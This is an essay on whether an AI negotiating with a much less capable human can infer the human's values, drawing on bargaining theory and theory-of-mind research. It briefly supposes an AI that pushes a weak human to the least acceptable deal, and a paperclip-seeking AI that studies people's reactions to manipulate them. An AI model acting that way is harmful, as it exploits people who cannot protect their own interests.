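# Can an AI model the values of a human it negotiates with when it sees that human as far less capable?

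## What a negotiator needs to know about the other side

In a negotiation, parties who want different things look for an agreement that each prefers to having none. People negotiate house sales, wages and tariff treaties. Much of the work is estimating what the other side wants and what it would refuse. People do this partly by assuming that the other person thinks roughly as they do.

An AI system that bargains with a human may not be able to rely on that assumption. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) note in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* that firms increasingly use language models (AI systems trained to predict text) in procurement, contracting and sales. The system may act for a client or, if it has aims of its own, for itself. Either way, it did not develop as a human mind does. It may also reason much better than the person it deals with, or believe that it does. Can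 an AI in that position still work out what the human values?

A party's *values* are what it cares about in an outcome and how much. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (Vente, Kimmig et al., 2020) describes the usual way to put these into numbers. An analyst divides the deal into issues, such as price and delivery date, and scores each possible settlement of each issue. The party's utility for a deal is the sum of these scores, each multiplied by a weight for how much the party cares about that issue. The weights represent the party's values. Its *reservation value* is the worst outcome it would accept rather than walk away.

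A *capability gap* is a large difference between two parties in reasoning, knowledge or planning, not in what they want. For example, a chess grandmaster and a beginner may want the same flat for the same reasons.

*Theory of mind* is the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from them. In a negotiation, it produces a *partner model*, one side's estimate of the other's priorities, limits and likely responses. *Mind or Message?* (2026), an audit of theory of mind in simulated negotiations, shows what a full partner model contains. A reader receives the public list of issues, a private table of points and the transcript. The reader must then report the partner's top priority, a complete ranking of priorities, a weight for each of five issues, an estimated reservation value and any compatible issues, meaning issues on which both sides want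 the same result, whether or not they have noticed. The reader also gives a confidence rating, which does not count towards accuracy because stated confidence often doesn't match actual knowledge.

### Bargaining when both sides know everything

The standard formal treatment starts from a case in which nobody needs a partner model because each side already has a perfect one. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can gain by cooperating in more than one way, and looked for the agreement that each should expect. He gave the outcome "no cooperation" a utility of zero for both, so that every other number measures a gain. He then imposed three conditions on the solution:

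- No other available agreement is better for both.
- If the parties would choose a certain agreement from a large set, they still choose it from a smaller set that contains it.
- If the set of possible gains is symmetrical between the two, they gain equally.

Only one point satisfies all three, and it is the agreement that maximises the product of the two gains:

(AI's utility − AI's reservation value) × (human's utility − human's reservation value)

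The proof rescales both utilities so that the point with the largest product of gains becomes (1, 1). No available point can then have gains that sum to more than 2, since otherwise some mixture of that point and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. So the whole set fits inside a square that is symmetric about the line of equal gains and has one edge on the line where gains sum to 2. The first and third conditions select (1, 1) from that square, and the second condition implies that (1, 1) is also the choice from the original, smaller set.

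Utility numbers have no natural unit, so multiplying all of one person's points by ten doesn't change what that person wants. It can change which deal has the largest sum of gains, but not which has the largest product, and this is a reason to maximise the product. In Nash's example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife, and the gains come to 12 for Bill and 5 for Jack. These numbers don't show that Bill gained more, because his points and Jack's are in different units. A negotiator therefore needs to know how the other side weighs one issue against another, but not whether the other side wants things "more" than it does.

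Nash assumes that both bargainers are "highly rational", that each can accurately compare his own desires, that they are equal in bargaining skill, and that each has "full knowledge of the ...". A capability gap undermines most of these assumptions. It most directly undermines equal skill, which Nash says his symmetry condition expresses. His solution therefore no longer predicts what an AI and a much weaker human will agree to, but it can still serve as a benchmark. Cosentino and colleagues use it that way when they measure how far a finished deal lies from the Nash solution.

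### A price and a delivery date

Suppose an AI is selling a machine to a human, and only the price and delivery date are left to negotiate. The AI wants a high price and a late date, while the human wants a low price and an early date. The AI cares more about price, so getting its way completely is worth 70 points on price and 30 on the date. The human cares more about the date, so those values are reversed. A compromise on either issue gives each side a proportional share of the points, and each side will reject any deal worth less than 40 points to it.

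If the AI takes its price and lets the human have the early date, each side gets 70. Meeting halfway on both issues, the obvious compromise, gives each side only 50 because it ignores their different priorities. *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent* (Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues, 2008) describes exchanges like the first deal, in which each side concedes on what matters little to it in return for what matters a lot. Negotiation researchers call this logrolling.

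The AI could instead have a wrong model of the human. Because it doesn't know the human's weights, it assumes they match its own, and so believes that price is worth 70 to the human and the date 30. This habit is called projection, and people have it too.

| Package | AI gets | Human gets | Nash product | What the projecting AI thinks the human gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway on both issues | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
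| AI's price, human's date | 70 | 70 | 900 | 30 |
| AI's price, plus three sevenths of the way to its date | 83 | 40 | 0 | 17 |

The AI predicts that the trade would leave the human with 30, below the reservation value, and never offers it. It assumes that all packages add up to 100 and that any point it gains is one the human loses, so it sees no joint gains to find. The halfway deal looks like the best available. The human accepts it and gets 50, as the AI predicted, so the AI gets no evidence that its model was wrong.

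Other offers would expose the error, though the AI might misread the human's response. Suppose the AI tries for 60 points. Under its wrong model, any package that achieves this leaves the human 40, just enough for the human to accept. The AI could get its 60 by taking six sevenths of the price range and giving up the date entirely. The human would actually get 74 and agree at once. The AI could also get 60 by taking three sevenths of the price range and the whole of the date, but the human would then get 17 and refuse. An AI that trusts the human's judgment would have reason to revise the weights, but one that sees the human as a poor reasoner could instead explain the refusal as a mistake. The problem is hard because that explanation will sometimes be right.

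### When the other side's values are unknown

Real negotiators start out uncertain about each other, and Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, described the regress this creates. If player 1 does not know player 2's payoffs, player 1 needs an expectation about them. But player 2's behaviour also depends on what player 2 expects player 1's payoffs to be, so player 1 needs an expectation about that expectation too. Player 1 then needs an expectation about what player 2 thinks player 1 expects, and so on without end.

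Harsanyi cut off the regress with a device that game theorists still use. He supposed that chance draws each player from a population of possible *types*. A type covers everything private about a player: what they want, what resources they have, and what they believe about others. Each player knows their own type but not the other's, and both know the probability of each type, much as card players know the deck and their own hand but not each other's.

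Suppose the human in the machine sale is one of two types. The "date type" has weights of 30 and 70, and the "price type" has the same weights as the AI, 70 and 30. The AI assigns probability q to the date type and makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Both types accept the halfway deal, which gives the AI 50. Only the date type accepts the trade, which gives the AI 70. If the price type refuses, the AI gets its reservation value of 40. The trade is therefore worth 70q + 40(1 − q), or 40 + 30q, on average, which is more than 50 when q is greater than one third.

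The AI can find the good deal without knowing the human's values, as long as it sees at least a one-in-three chance, q, that the human's priorities differ from its own. If it can make further offers after a refusal, a smaller q may be enough. Projection is harmful because it sets q to zero.

Harsanyi started from an approach closer to projection before he arrived at types. According to Fontaine's *The homeless observer* (2010), he worked in the 1950s on how a theorist can learn about the people under study, and relied on empathetic understanding. He later moved to the more distanced view of game theory and to what the agents themselves do not know about each other. A type can represent someone quite unlike the modeller, provided that the modeller thought to include it among the possible types.

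Harsanyi's framework is still harder to apply when one side is far more capable than the other. His main case requires both sides' probabilities to derive from one shared distribution, which an AI and a human with very different knowledge may not have, though he also extends the theory to players whose probabilities can't be derived this way. He assumes that every player assigns probabilities to the unknowns and maximises expected payoff, so his types differ in wants, means and information but not in how well they reason.

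In one of his simplifications, Harsanyi treats a move that a player cannot make as a move with a payoff so bad that the player never chooses it. This doesn't change predictions of how the player will act, but it causes trouble when the goal is to learn the player's values. If an AI applies the same treatment to a human who never proposes trading price for date because the idea has not occurred to them, it cannot distinguish that human from one who detests the trade.

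### Knowing, predicting, using and caring

An AI that closes the machine sale at 70 points each has done four things that are easy to confuse. It knew what the human values, predicted that the human would say yes, and used both to build an offer. It also stopped at 70 when it could have pushed for 83 and left the human with 40, as the last row of the table shows. A capability gap affects each of these differently.

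**Knowing what the human values.** The buyer's weights are 30 and 70 however badly the buyer reasons, but the capability gap affects the evidence for them. The buyer's offers and refusals come partly from values and partly from mistakes, and the AI has to separate the two. Greater intelligence helps, but only if the record of choices contains enough information to tell them apart.

An AI can predict what a human will do without knowing the human's values. Vente and colleagues report that designers of automated negotiators often have their systems estimate the probability that an opponent will accept a proposal, or forecast the opponent's next bids from previous ones. If a buyer always takes an even split, a system can learn that without learning why. An AI may also have the buyer's weights exactly right and still predict wrongly, because the buyer fails to add up the points and turns down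 a deal worth 70.

It is unclear whether a weaker partner is easier to predict. The AI has less to compute when a person looks fewer steps ahead, but that person's mistakes can be erratic. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, pointed out that a threat of mutual destruction does not deter an adversary who cannot understand it. More generally, he denied that intelligence or skill in debate is always an advantage in bargaining. A sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as someone who really is. When the parties are dividing a fixed gain, each is guided mainly by what it expects the other to accept, and the side that visibly cannot make concessions often wins.

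There is direct evidence that a language model can know what the other side wants without using that knowledge well in its offers. Cosentino and colleagues had language models bargain over a car with ten contract terms and randomly drawn weights, 100 times in each condition. In some conditions, one side received a ranked summary of the other's preferences. In their reasoning traces, the informed models named the partner's priorities early and mostly correctly, but they gained little from the information. On a scale where 0 is the walk-away point and 1 is the ideal deal, telling the seller what the buyer wanted raised the buyer's average result by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. Sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without asking for enough in return.

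The main experiments ran on Qwen3-235B, with a replication on DeepSeek-R1. Both models date from 2025, and stronger systems may do better. Both negotiators were AI, so the result doesn't show how a capability gap between the parties would matter. It does show that knowing a partner's values well doesn't guarantee using that knowledge well. With a human partner, a capability gap could add a further obstacle, because an ingenious package is useless if the human can't see how it benefits them. A gap could also make knowledge of the partner less necessary, if a much stronger bargainer gets acceptable deals with a poor model of its partner and so never has a reason to improve it.

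An AI can know what a human values without caring about it, so an accurate model of the human doesn't determine what the AI will offer. With the same correct weights of 30 and 70, it could make the offer that gives each side 70 or the one that leaves the human with 40. Cosentino and colleagues define full strategic use as making the second kind of offer, where the negotiator picks the agreement that is best for itself among those the partner would barely accept.

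Experiments on people show that understanding the other side and sympathizing with it can affect a negotiation differently. Galinsky and colleagues ran a job negotiation between business students, with eight issues and at most 13,200 points for the pair. They told some recruiters to work out what the candidate was thinking, others to imagine what the candidate was feeling, and a control group to focus on their own role. Recruiters who attended to thoughts averaged 6,220 points, against 5,515 in the control group. Those who attended to feelings averaged 5,092, while the candidates opposite them averaged 6,619, the highest of any group. The drop from 5,515 to 5,092 was not statistically significant, and the pairs' joint totals did not differ reliably between the two kinds of instruction, so the case for understanding over empathy is weaker than the averages suggest. The clearer finding is that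 sympathy shifted points to the other side.

A negotiator facing an equal who does not care about its interests can still protect itself by bargaining hard. A much weaker human is less able to do this. They may not notice that they could have got 70 points instead of the 40 offered, and they may accidentally reveal their reservation value. Their outcome then depends more on whether the AI, or its client, wants them to do well. A more accurate model of the human would not be enough to help them, because the AI would also need one to find the offer that leaves them with exactly 40 points.

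## How people use their own minds to predict others

In the machine sale, the projecting AI misjudged the buyer because it assumed the buyer shared its priorities. People often make the same assumption about each other. Some philosophers think human theory of mind mostly works this way, and several theories of bargaining depend on it.

### Simulation and theory

Simulation theory is one of philosophers' two main accounts of how people predict each other. It holds that people use their own minds as models of other people's. They pretend to have the other person's beliefs and desires, use their ordinary decision-making to work out what to do, and treat the result as a prediction instead of acting on it. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal introduced the theory in 1986, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation*, and Alvin Goldman and others developed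 it.

Supporters of the rival account, "theory theory", think that people rely on general knowledge about behaviour, much of which they never put into words. On this account, people combine that knowledge with what they know of a particular person's beliefs and desires to predict what that person will do (Gandjour, 2024, *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*).

Suppose the buyer's factory is idle until the new machine arrives. A seller who simulates would imagine owning the factory, notice how urgent delivery feels, and conclude that the buyer will pay for an early date. A seller who uses a theory would rely on knowing that owners of idle factories usually pay for speed, and may not feel any urgency.

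Only simulation depends on the two minds being alike. Metapsychology's review of Goldman's book *Simulating Minds* compares theory and simulation to two ways of testing a bridge. An engineer can calculate the bridge's strength from the laws of physics, or put a scale model in a wind tunnel. The calculation needs no model, but the wind-tunnel test is informative only if the model behaves as the bridge would. Many philosophers now combine the two accounts. Gandjour notes that Goldman gives theory a supporting role, while Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich make theory the main method and simulation the supplement.

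A capability gap makes simulation harder even between similar minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes simulators as solving the other person's problem themselves, adjusting for obvious differences such as skill. A chess grandmaster can try to predict a beginner's move by looking fewer moves ahead. But beginners also overlook immediate threats, and the grandmaster can't work out which ones just by thinking about the position. That takes general knowledge about beginners or memories of having been one. An AI was never a human beginner, so it would have to get all of these adjustments from knowledge about people.

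### Harsanyi's similarity postulate

Economists had to consider how alike people are when they tried to compare how much different people want things. *Remarks on interpersonal utility theory* (1974) gives the example of two children who disagree about lunch. Adam loves clams and finds tomatoes repulsive, while Eve slightly prefers tomato soup to clam chowder. Most people would conclude that Adam cares more about the choice, but the children's rankings alone don't show this, because they record only which soup each child prefers.

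Nash's bargaining solution needs no such comparison. A negotiator who wants to know which side would benefit more from a concession does need one.

Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, sets out how people could make these comparisons. He writes the utility that person i gets from a situation as

Uᵢ(Aᵢ) = V(Aᵢ, Rᵢ)

Aᵢ is the resources available to person i. Rᵢ lists the psychological characteristics that make person i's tastes differ from other people's, including the effects of genes, education and experience. V represents the psychological laws that determine utility from these resources and characteristics. Harsanyi assumes that R includes every difference between people, so V is the same for everyone.

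Nobody knows V, so people have to use their own rough estimate of it. For this, Harsanyi relies on what he elsewhere calls the similarity postulate, the assumption that other people react much as you would, after allowing for known differences in taste and background. He doesn't claim to have proved it but, according to Gandjour, defends it on pragmatic grounds as the simplest and least arbitrary hypothesis available.

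Harsanyi expects people to make significant errors in judging others, particularly those from a very different culture or social background. He imagines meeting admirers of an esoteric kind of abstract art that he does not enjoy despite his best efforts. He may have no way to tell whether they enjoy it greatly or are deceiving themselves.

An AI could use Harsanyi's equation without being human if it had a good estimate of V, which it might learn from data about people. It couldn't easily estimate V from its own reactions, though, and the pragmatic defence of the similarity postulate would be much weaker. Two humans share a body plan and an evolutionary history, so it is sensible to assume by default that they react similarly. That assumption is much less natural for a human and a system with a different origin.

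Gandjour describes an argument by the philosopher Mauro Rossi that people can interpret each other's behaviour at all only because they accept the similarity postulate, believing that others would form the same preferences in the same circumstances. If Rossi is right, an AI that couldn't assume this would have trouble attributing any wants to a human. A theory theorist can reply that general laws of behaviour also make interpretation possible, since physicists interpret the behaviour of particles without supposing that they themselves would act similarly in the particles' place. This reply works only if an AI can learn good enough laws of human behaviour, which is an empirical question.

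Another philosopher, Matthew Adler, doubts that people can always imagine themselves as someone else. In an example that Gandjour reports, an observer born in 1980 has to compare a life in the first century BC with one in the sixteenth century AD. The observer can't acquire either birth date without becoming a different person. Adler proposes that the observer instead judge each life from the outside, with complete sympathy for the person living it and using everything known about them. Gandjour considers this closer to the theory account. This approach would suit an observer quite unlike the people it judges, but it requires the observer to care about them.

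A much more capable observer faces a further difficulty in telling a person's mistakes from their tastes. In an earlier essay on utilitarianism, Harsanyi distinguishes a person's *manifest* preferences, which show in behaviour, from their *true* preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned with the greatest care. An observer might try to find the true preferences by asking "What would I want in this person's position?" This rightly replaces the person's reasoning and information with better ones, but it may also replace their tastes. A buyer who pays extra for a quiet machine could be making an error, or could hate noise. Harsanyi insists that the person's own preferences remain the final standard, so the observer has to improve the reasoning without changing the tastes.

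### Binmore's empathetic preferences

Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, agrees with Harsanyi that rational ethics would have little content if nobody could compare different people's utilities. Binmore separates personal preferences, which concern what someone wants for themselves, from *empathetic* preferences, which rank being one person in one situation against being another person in a different one. For example, someone might rather be the buyer with an early machine than the seller with a high price.

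To form such a preference properly, an observer has to imagine the buyer's position with the buyer's tastes and the seller's position with the seller's tastes. The ranking then adds a rate of exchange between the two people's utilities, which neither set of tastes contains. An observer who is indifferent between gaining 10 points as the buyer and 20 points as the seller is treating one buyer point as worth two seller points.

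Different observers could use different rates. In Binmore's account, people in the same society come to use similar ones because biological and cultural evolution shaped their empathetic preferences together. They can then often agree on what is fair without much discussion. An AI might learn a society's rates as an outsider, but it would have no reason to start with them.

### Acting on a bargain nobody has struck

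Prediction gets harder when each side's best move depends on the other's. *Unwritten rules* (Misyak, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with the Hi–Lo game. Two players each choose "Hi" or "Lo" without communicating. Each gets $10 if both choose Hi, $1 if both choose Lo, and nothing if their choices differ.

Almost anyone can see that both should choose Hi, but neither account of theory of mind explains why. A player who simulates the other has to simulate someone who is simulating them, which requires another simulation, and so on. Applying a theory of the other player leads to the same regress, because a good theory would include the other player's own theorising.

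Misyak and colleagues suggest that people coordinate by *virtual bargaining*. Each player works out what they would agree to if they could talk, then does their part without talking. In Hi–Lo, where both players get more if they both choose Hi than if they both choose Lo, they would obviously agree on Hi. The idea also covers people with unequal power. If a despot and a servant have to carry a table, both know that negotiating would end with the servant walking the longer way round, so the servant goes that way without being told.

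Misyak and Chater (2014), in *Virtual bargaining*, test the idea with a game where its prediction conflicts with that of standard game theory. They start from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player either cooperates or defects. In their version, each player gets 30 points if both cooperate and 20 if both defect, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets 40. They add a third move, the "boobytrap", which is the same as cooperating except that the player who chooses it loses 1 point and an opponent who defects against it gets −100.

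In standard theory, nobody should play the boobytrap, because cooperating always scores 1 point more. Without it, the game is an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, and both players defect and get 20 points each. Players who could negotiate would do better, for example by agreeing to both play the boobytrap and get 29 each. Either could then gain a point by switching to cooperation, but this wouldn't hurt the other player, and defecting would be disastrous. Misyak and Chater call an agreement *feasible* if neither side can profit from breaking it at the other's expense. Among feasible agreements, they pick the one with the largest Nash product.

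The players could do better still by using the boobytrap only occasionally. If each plays it 1 time in 14 and otherwise cooperates, a defector expects

(13/14 × 40) + (1/14 × −100) = 30

which is no more than a cooperator gets. Slightly more frequent boobytraps are enough to make defection unprofitable. Misyak and Chater report that participants' choices fitted virtual bargaining well and didn't match the standard prediction. Le Pargneux, Zeitoun and colleagues (2024) later ran two experiments on a different coordination game, with 125 and 133 participants, and found that a virtual bargaining model fitted individual behaviour better than the alternatives they tried.

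These results are evidence about how people behave with other people. The method requires both sides to imagine the same agreement, which a capability gap could prevent. *Representational change is integral to reasoning* describes a game that illustrates this. A sender knows which of three boxes contain bananas and which contain scorpions. The sender can mark one box to guide a receiver, who knows only how many boxes of each kind there are. When one box has bananas, the sender can mark it to mean "open this". When two do, the sender can identify both by marking the scorpion box, but only if the receiver realises that the mark now means "avoid this".

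An AI gains nothing from a clever signal if the human interprets it in the usual way. In virtual bargaining, the AI must look for the agreement the human would find obvious, which may not be the best one available. In the boobytrap game, that might mean settling for 29 points each instead of relying on the human to work out the 1-in-14 mixture.

Human players using virtual bargaining can also fail to imagine the same agreement. *The Paradox of Social Interaction* lists projecting one's own interests onto the other side among the errors that can make the process fail. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* raises the more basic objection that people never actually made the agreement they would have made, so it gives neither of them a rational ground to expect the other to comply. This is a serious problem for virtual bargaining as a theory of what rational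 players should do, but it matters less for predicting humans, who may act on imaginary agreements anyway. An AI could use the theory to predict them without treating such agreements as binding on itself.

An AI would still need to know how people bargain. *How could we make a social robot?* points out that an engineer has to supply a theory of bargaining, while a psychologist can leave the details to someone else and just say that people simulate a negotiation in their heads. Game theorists have found such a theory difficult to produce even for the sale of a single item when neither the buyer nor the seller knows how much the other values it.

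### Yudkowsky's "Sympathetic Minds"

In *Sympathetic Minds*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that humans can predict each other only because their brains are similar. People can understand gravity or a car by observing it and building a theory, but he argues that a brain is too complex for anyone to think of good enough hypotheses in a lifetime. Instead, people put their own brain into a state similar to the other person's and observe it, which he calls empathy.

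Theory theorists would dispute that humans can predict others only by using their own minds as a model. Yudkowsky limits the claim to humans. He writes that an AI could run a separate model of a human mind, using different algorithms from its own, and would not need to put itself in the human's place. If humans have to rely on empathy because they can't search through enough hypotheses, a much more capable mind may not have to, and its better reasoning could make up for being unlike a human.

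However, Yudkowsky doesn't show that an AI could build such a model. Being able to consider many hypotheses helps only if the AI has evidence to choose between them, and a single negotiation provides very little. The AI would need to have learned about people beforehand.

Yudkowsky also distinguishes empathy from *sympathy*, which means being pleased when someone else is pleased and hurt when they are hurt. He speculates that sympathy evolved easily in humans because the machinery for empathy was already there. An AI that models people directly would lack this link. He imagines one that wants only paperclips and has to deal with humans to get them. It would study their reactions and act in ways that made them friendly towards it, much as a person learns which levers to pull on a machine.

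### What people do with their own perspective

Experiments on humans show how well the method works when the two brains are similar. In *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment*, Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004) proposed that people start from their own view of a situation and adjust away from it step by step until they reach an answer that seems plausible. In some of their experiments, participants learned whether the speaker of an ambiguous message was sincere or sarcastic, then predicted how people without that information would understand it. Their predictions were biased towards what they themselves knew.

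Participants also took longer to say that someone else would see things differently than to say that the person would agree with them. Time pressure increased the bias towards their own view, and paying them for accuracy reduced it. These results suggest that people start from their own view and stop adjusting too early because adjusting takes effort. The participants were predicting people very like themselves, so their errors came only from differences in information, and a difference in capability would give them more to adjust for.

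Ames (2004) found in *Inside the Mind Reader's Tool Kit* that people projected more onto someone who seemed generally similar to them, and relied more on stereotypes of the person's group when the person seemed different. In the terms used above, people shift from simulation towards a crude theory as perceived similarity falls. An AI that followed the same pattern and saw humans as far less capable might stop projecting onto the buyer, but then treat the buyer as a typical weak reasoner instead of learning what this buyer wants.

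Negotiators often assume that the other side has the same priorities as they do but wants the opposite outcome on every issue. In *Social Perception in Negotiation*, Thompson and Hastie (1990) had pairs of people bargain over several issues. Each person had a private table showing how many points each outcome was worth, and estimated the other side's points at different stages. Some issues mattered more to one side than to the other, and on others both sides wanted the same thing. Most negotiators first believed that the other side's interests were directly opposed to theirs. Those who corrected this within the first few minutes tended to earn more points. Many never noticed the compatible issues, and some pairs settled on terms that were worse for both.

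These negotiators made two different errors. They projected their own priorities, assuming that the other side cared about each issue as much as they did, and so missed trades like the one in the machine sale. They also assumed that the other side wanted the opposite on every issue. Projection would have helped them on compatible issues, where both sides want the same thing. If buyer and seller both want the seller's own engineers to install the machine, a seller who assumes that the buyer shares this preference is right, while one who expects conflict may think the buyer has to be compensated for agreeing.

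Telling people to consider the other side's view can help, as it did for the recruiters in the job negotiation that Galinsky and colleagues ran. The same researchers studied the sale of a petrol station in which the buyer's highest price was below the seller's lowest, so no deal on price alone was possible. Negotiators who considered the other side's thinking were more likely to find an agreement that met both sides' other needs. The brief instruction seems to have made people use an ability they had been neglecting.

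### How much a person's own case is worth

Despite these errors, projection can be accurate when most people share a preference. Suppose 90% of people prefer a quiet machine to a loud one. A randomly chosen person who knows nothing about another, but assumes they share the same preference, will be right 82% of the time, because both prefer quiet machines 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both prefer loud ones 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If people are evenly split, projection is no better than a coin toss. An AI's preference may be unrelated to what most humans prefer. If it prefers loud machines, projection will make it wrong about 90% of people.

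A person's own preference is also weak evidence about other people's preferences. Suppose a human seller cares most about price and has no idea what proportion of people do, so that every proportion seems equally likely. If the seller and buyer come from the same population, the seller's own case counts as one observation. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for this situation, that observation raises the estimated chance that the buyer also cares most about price from 1/2 to 2/3. This leaves a 1/3 chance that the buyer cares most about the date, which is the chance at which the trade and the halfway deal were equally attractive.

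An AI from outside the population should stay at 1/2, and at those odds it should offer the trade. It can easily make up for the missing observation by meeting buyers. After meeting 20 buyers, 5 of whom cared most about price, it would estimate a 6/22 (27%) chance that the next one will too. A human seller who also counted their own case would estimate 7/23 (30%).

That calculation begins after the question has been framed as price against date. A human seller's similarity to the buyer is more useful before that point, because it suggests what the buyer might care about. Without any data, the seller can guess that the buyer might hate noise, fear looking foolish in front of a boss or want to be home by six. People can make many such guesses with almost no effort, and many of them are right. They go wrong mainly by correcting these guesses too little when the other person turns out to be different.

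## How well people read minds unlike their own

People probably differ from each other far less than they differ from an AI, but they do differ in temperament, politics, neurology and rank. Experiments on these differences provide the closest evidence on whether an observer has to resemble someone to understand them. Some also test whether observers become less accurate when they have more power or knowledge than the person they are judging. Research on animals covers much larger differences.

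### Placing a mind among possible minds

Conway, Catmur and Bird (2019), in *Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds*, argue that to infer what someone is thinking, people first judge what kind of mind that person has. They describe possible minds as points in a "mind-space", whose dimensions are the ways in which minds differ, such as intelligence, forgetfulness or suspiciousness. A prediction then depends on the other person's situation and on where their mind lies in the space. In simulation theory, by contrast, observers use their own minds as the model for other people's.

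They illustrate this with the Sally–Anne task, a standard test of theory of mind. Sally puts a ball in her basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. When asked where Sally will look for the ball, the answer usually counted as correct is the basket. But if Sally is very suspicious, she may assume Anne has stolen the ball, and so check the box first. An observer who doesn't know how suspicious Sally is, or doesn't consider suspiciousness at all, will wrongly predict that she looks in the basket.

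Conway and colleagues expect the more precise source of information to count for more. If a bear is chasing someone, the situation reveals most of what they are thinking, and their personality hardly matters. In the machine sale, suppose the seller is estimating how many of 100 points the buyer puts on the delivery date. The buyer's idle factory suggests 70, give or take 10. The buyer also seems to be a patient person, which suggests 40, give or take 20. A standard way to combine the two is to weight each estimate by one over the square of its uncertainty:

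(70/10² + 40/20²) ÷ (1/10² + 1/20²) = 64

That is close to the true figure of 70. If the seller were too sure about the buyer's patience and put the uncertainty at 5 instead of 20, the estimate would be 46, and the seller would wrongly conclude that the buyer cares more about price.

Dimensions can also be correlated. If suspicious people tend to be aggressive, learning that someone is suspicious is a reason to expect aggression. This saves effort when the correlation is real. But an AI that wrongly believed poor reasoners have simple wants could misjudge a buyer's values just from seeing the buyer make arithmetic mistakes.

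On this account, an observer who knows nothing about someone assumes an average mind, not a copy of their own. Likeness is useful but not required. Observers who are close to average, or who resemble the other person, can use themselves as a model because they have far more data about their own reactions than about anyone else's. This works only if they correctly judge how they compare with others. Someone who overestimates their own intelligence will misjudge who resembles them.

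Conway and colleagues expect mind-space to depend on experience, as face recognition does. People are better at telling apart faces from their own ethnic group, probably because they have learned which features vary within it. Practice with another group's faces helps, but it slightly reduces accuracy with their own group's faces. The same process would give people poor models of minds unlike those they usually meet, and Conway and colleagues mention failed negotiations with unfamiliar people as a possible result.

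### Checking predictions against what people really thought

Most tests of theory of mind use fictional characters, who have no real thoughts to check answers against. Long, Cuve and colleagues (2022) used real people instead in *Novel theory of mind task demonstrates representation of minds*. Eight volunteers took a personality questionnaire and an IQ test, then held mock job interviews in pairs. During and after each interview, they privately reported their thoughts, such as how well they believed they were doing. Another 55 people watched the recordings, rated the volunteers' personalities and predicted their reported thoughts.

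Observers who misjudged a candidate's personality also tended to misjudge the candidate's thoughts. On average, overrating a trait by one point on a five-point scale went with overestimating an answer by 0.89 points on a 100-point scale. The average is small partly because effects in opposite directions cancel out. For example, an observer who overrates a candidate's anxiety might overestimate how nervous the candidate felt and underestimate how confident the candidate felt. The effect of a single trait on a single answer was often several points.

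Participants who knew more about which personality traits tend to go together in the population also rated the volunteers more accurately. Long and colleagues report an earlier finding by Conway's group that people are better at locating others in mind-space when those others resemble them. These results support the mind-space account, but all participants had to rate personality before predicting thoughts, and people may not do this unprompted.

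Payne, Bird and Catmur (2025), in *Feedback on Mental State Inferences Improves Accuracy and Awareness*, tested how well people predict the opinions of those they disagree with. American participants saw one opinion of a real survey respondent and predicted that person's answer to a related question on a five-point scale. They chose the exact answer 44% of the time when they broadly shared the first opinion and 38% of the time when they disagreed with it. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

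Participants were modestly less accurate when they disagreed with the respondent, but they barely noticed. Their average confidence fell only from 73 to 71 out of 100, and it tracked their accuracy about half as well as when they agreed. Lack of effort may not be the cause, since Payne and colleagues cite earlier work in which people were just as willing to think about the minds of those they disagreed with.

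Projection could explain some of the difference. The two opinions in each pair tended to go together, so a participant who shared someone's first opinion was more likely to share the second. Participants who guessed by giving their own answer would therefore be right more often about people they agreed with, even if they understood both groups equally well.

Payne and colleagues also tried to correct the errors. In one experiment, they told some participants the true answers to eight questions those participants had got wrong. This lowered their confidence but didn't make them more accurate about other people. In another, participants learned which of their predictions were wrong and could change them, and their accuracy about those same people improved. Some of this improvement would come from elimination alone, since someone who starts with 45% right and guesses among the four remaining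 options for the rest would reach 59%. A refusal in a negotiation gives similarly limited feedback.

More exposure to a group may help people understand its members where a few corrections don't. *The influence of in-groups and out-groups on the theory-of-mind processing* describes research in which Chinese and American participants judged a group's emotions faster and more accurately the more exposure they had to that group. It also describes a study of Turkish children who reasoned equally well about Turks, Syrians living in Turkey and northern Europeans in general, but inferred the thoughts of Turks more accurately, so their general reasoning ability did not make up for knowing less about the other two groups.

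### Autistic and non-autistic people

Psychologists long treated autistic people's difficulties in understanding others as a deficit in autistic people. The sociologist Damian Milton proposed that autistic and non-autistic people have difficulty understanding each other, which he called the "double empathy problem". According to *The social self*, he thinks any two people can fail to understand each other, but this is more likely when their dispositions are very different. *Do you feel me?* notes that he based the idea on his own experience, anecdotes and a small amount of qualitative data, and experiments came later.

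*Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known of these experiments, which Crompton led in 2020. As in the game of Telephone, the first person in each chain heard a story and retold it to the second, who retold it to the third, and so on. The 72 participants were split into chains that were all autistic, all non-autistic or mixed. Autistic chains preserved the story as well as non-autistic chains did, but mixed chains lost details faster and their members reported less rapport with each other.

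The 2025 study repeated the experiment with 311 people in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas, and added a factual passage. A journal accepted the plan before the researchers collected any data. They predicted that mixed chains would again do worse, but found no significant difference between the three kinds of chain. The data favoured a model without the kind of chain over one with it, by a factor of about 8 for the story and 125 for the factual passage.

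The two studies conflict on whether mixing autistic and non-autistic people harms communication. In both, autistic people passed information to each other about as well as non-autistic people did, although in the 2025 study chains of autistic people lost details of the fictional story slightly faster.

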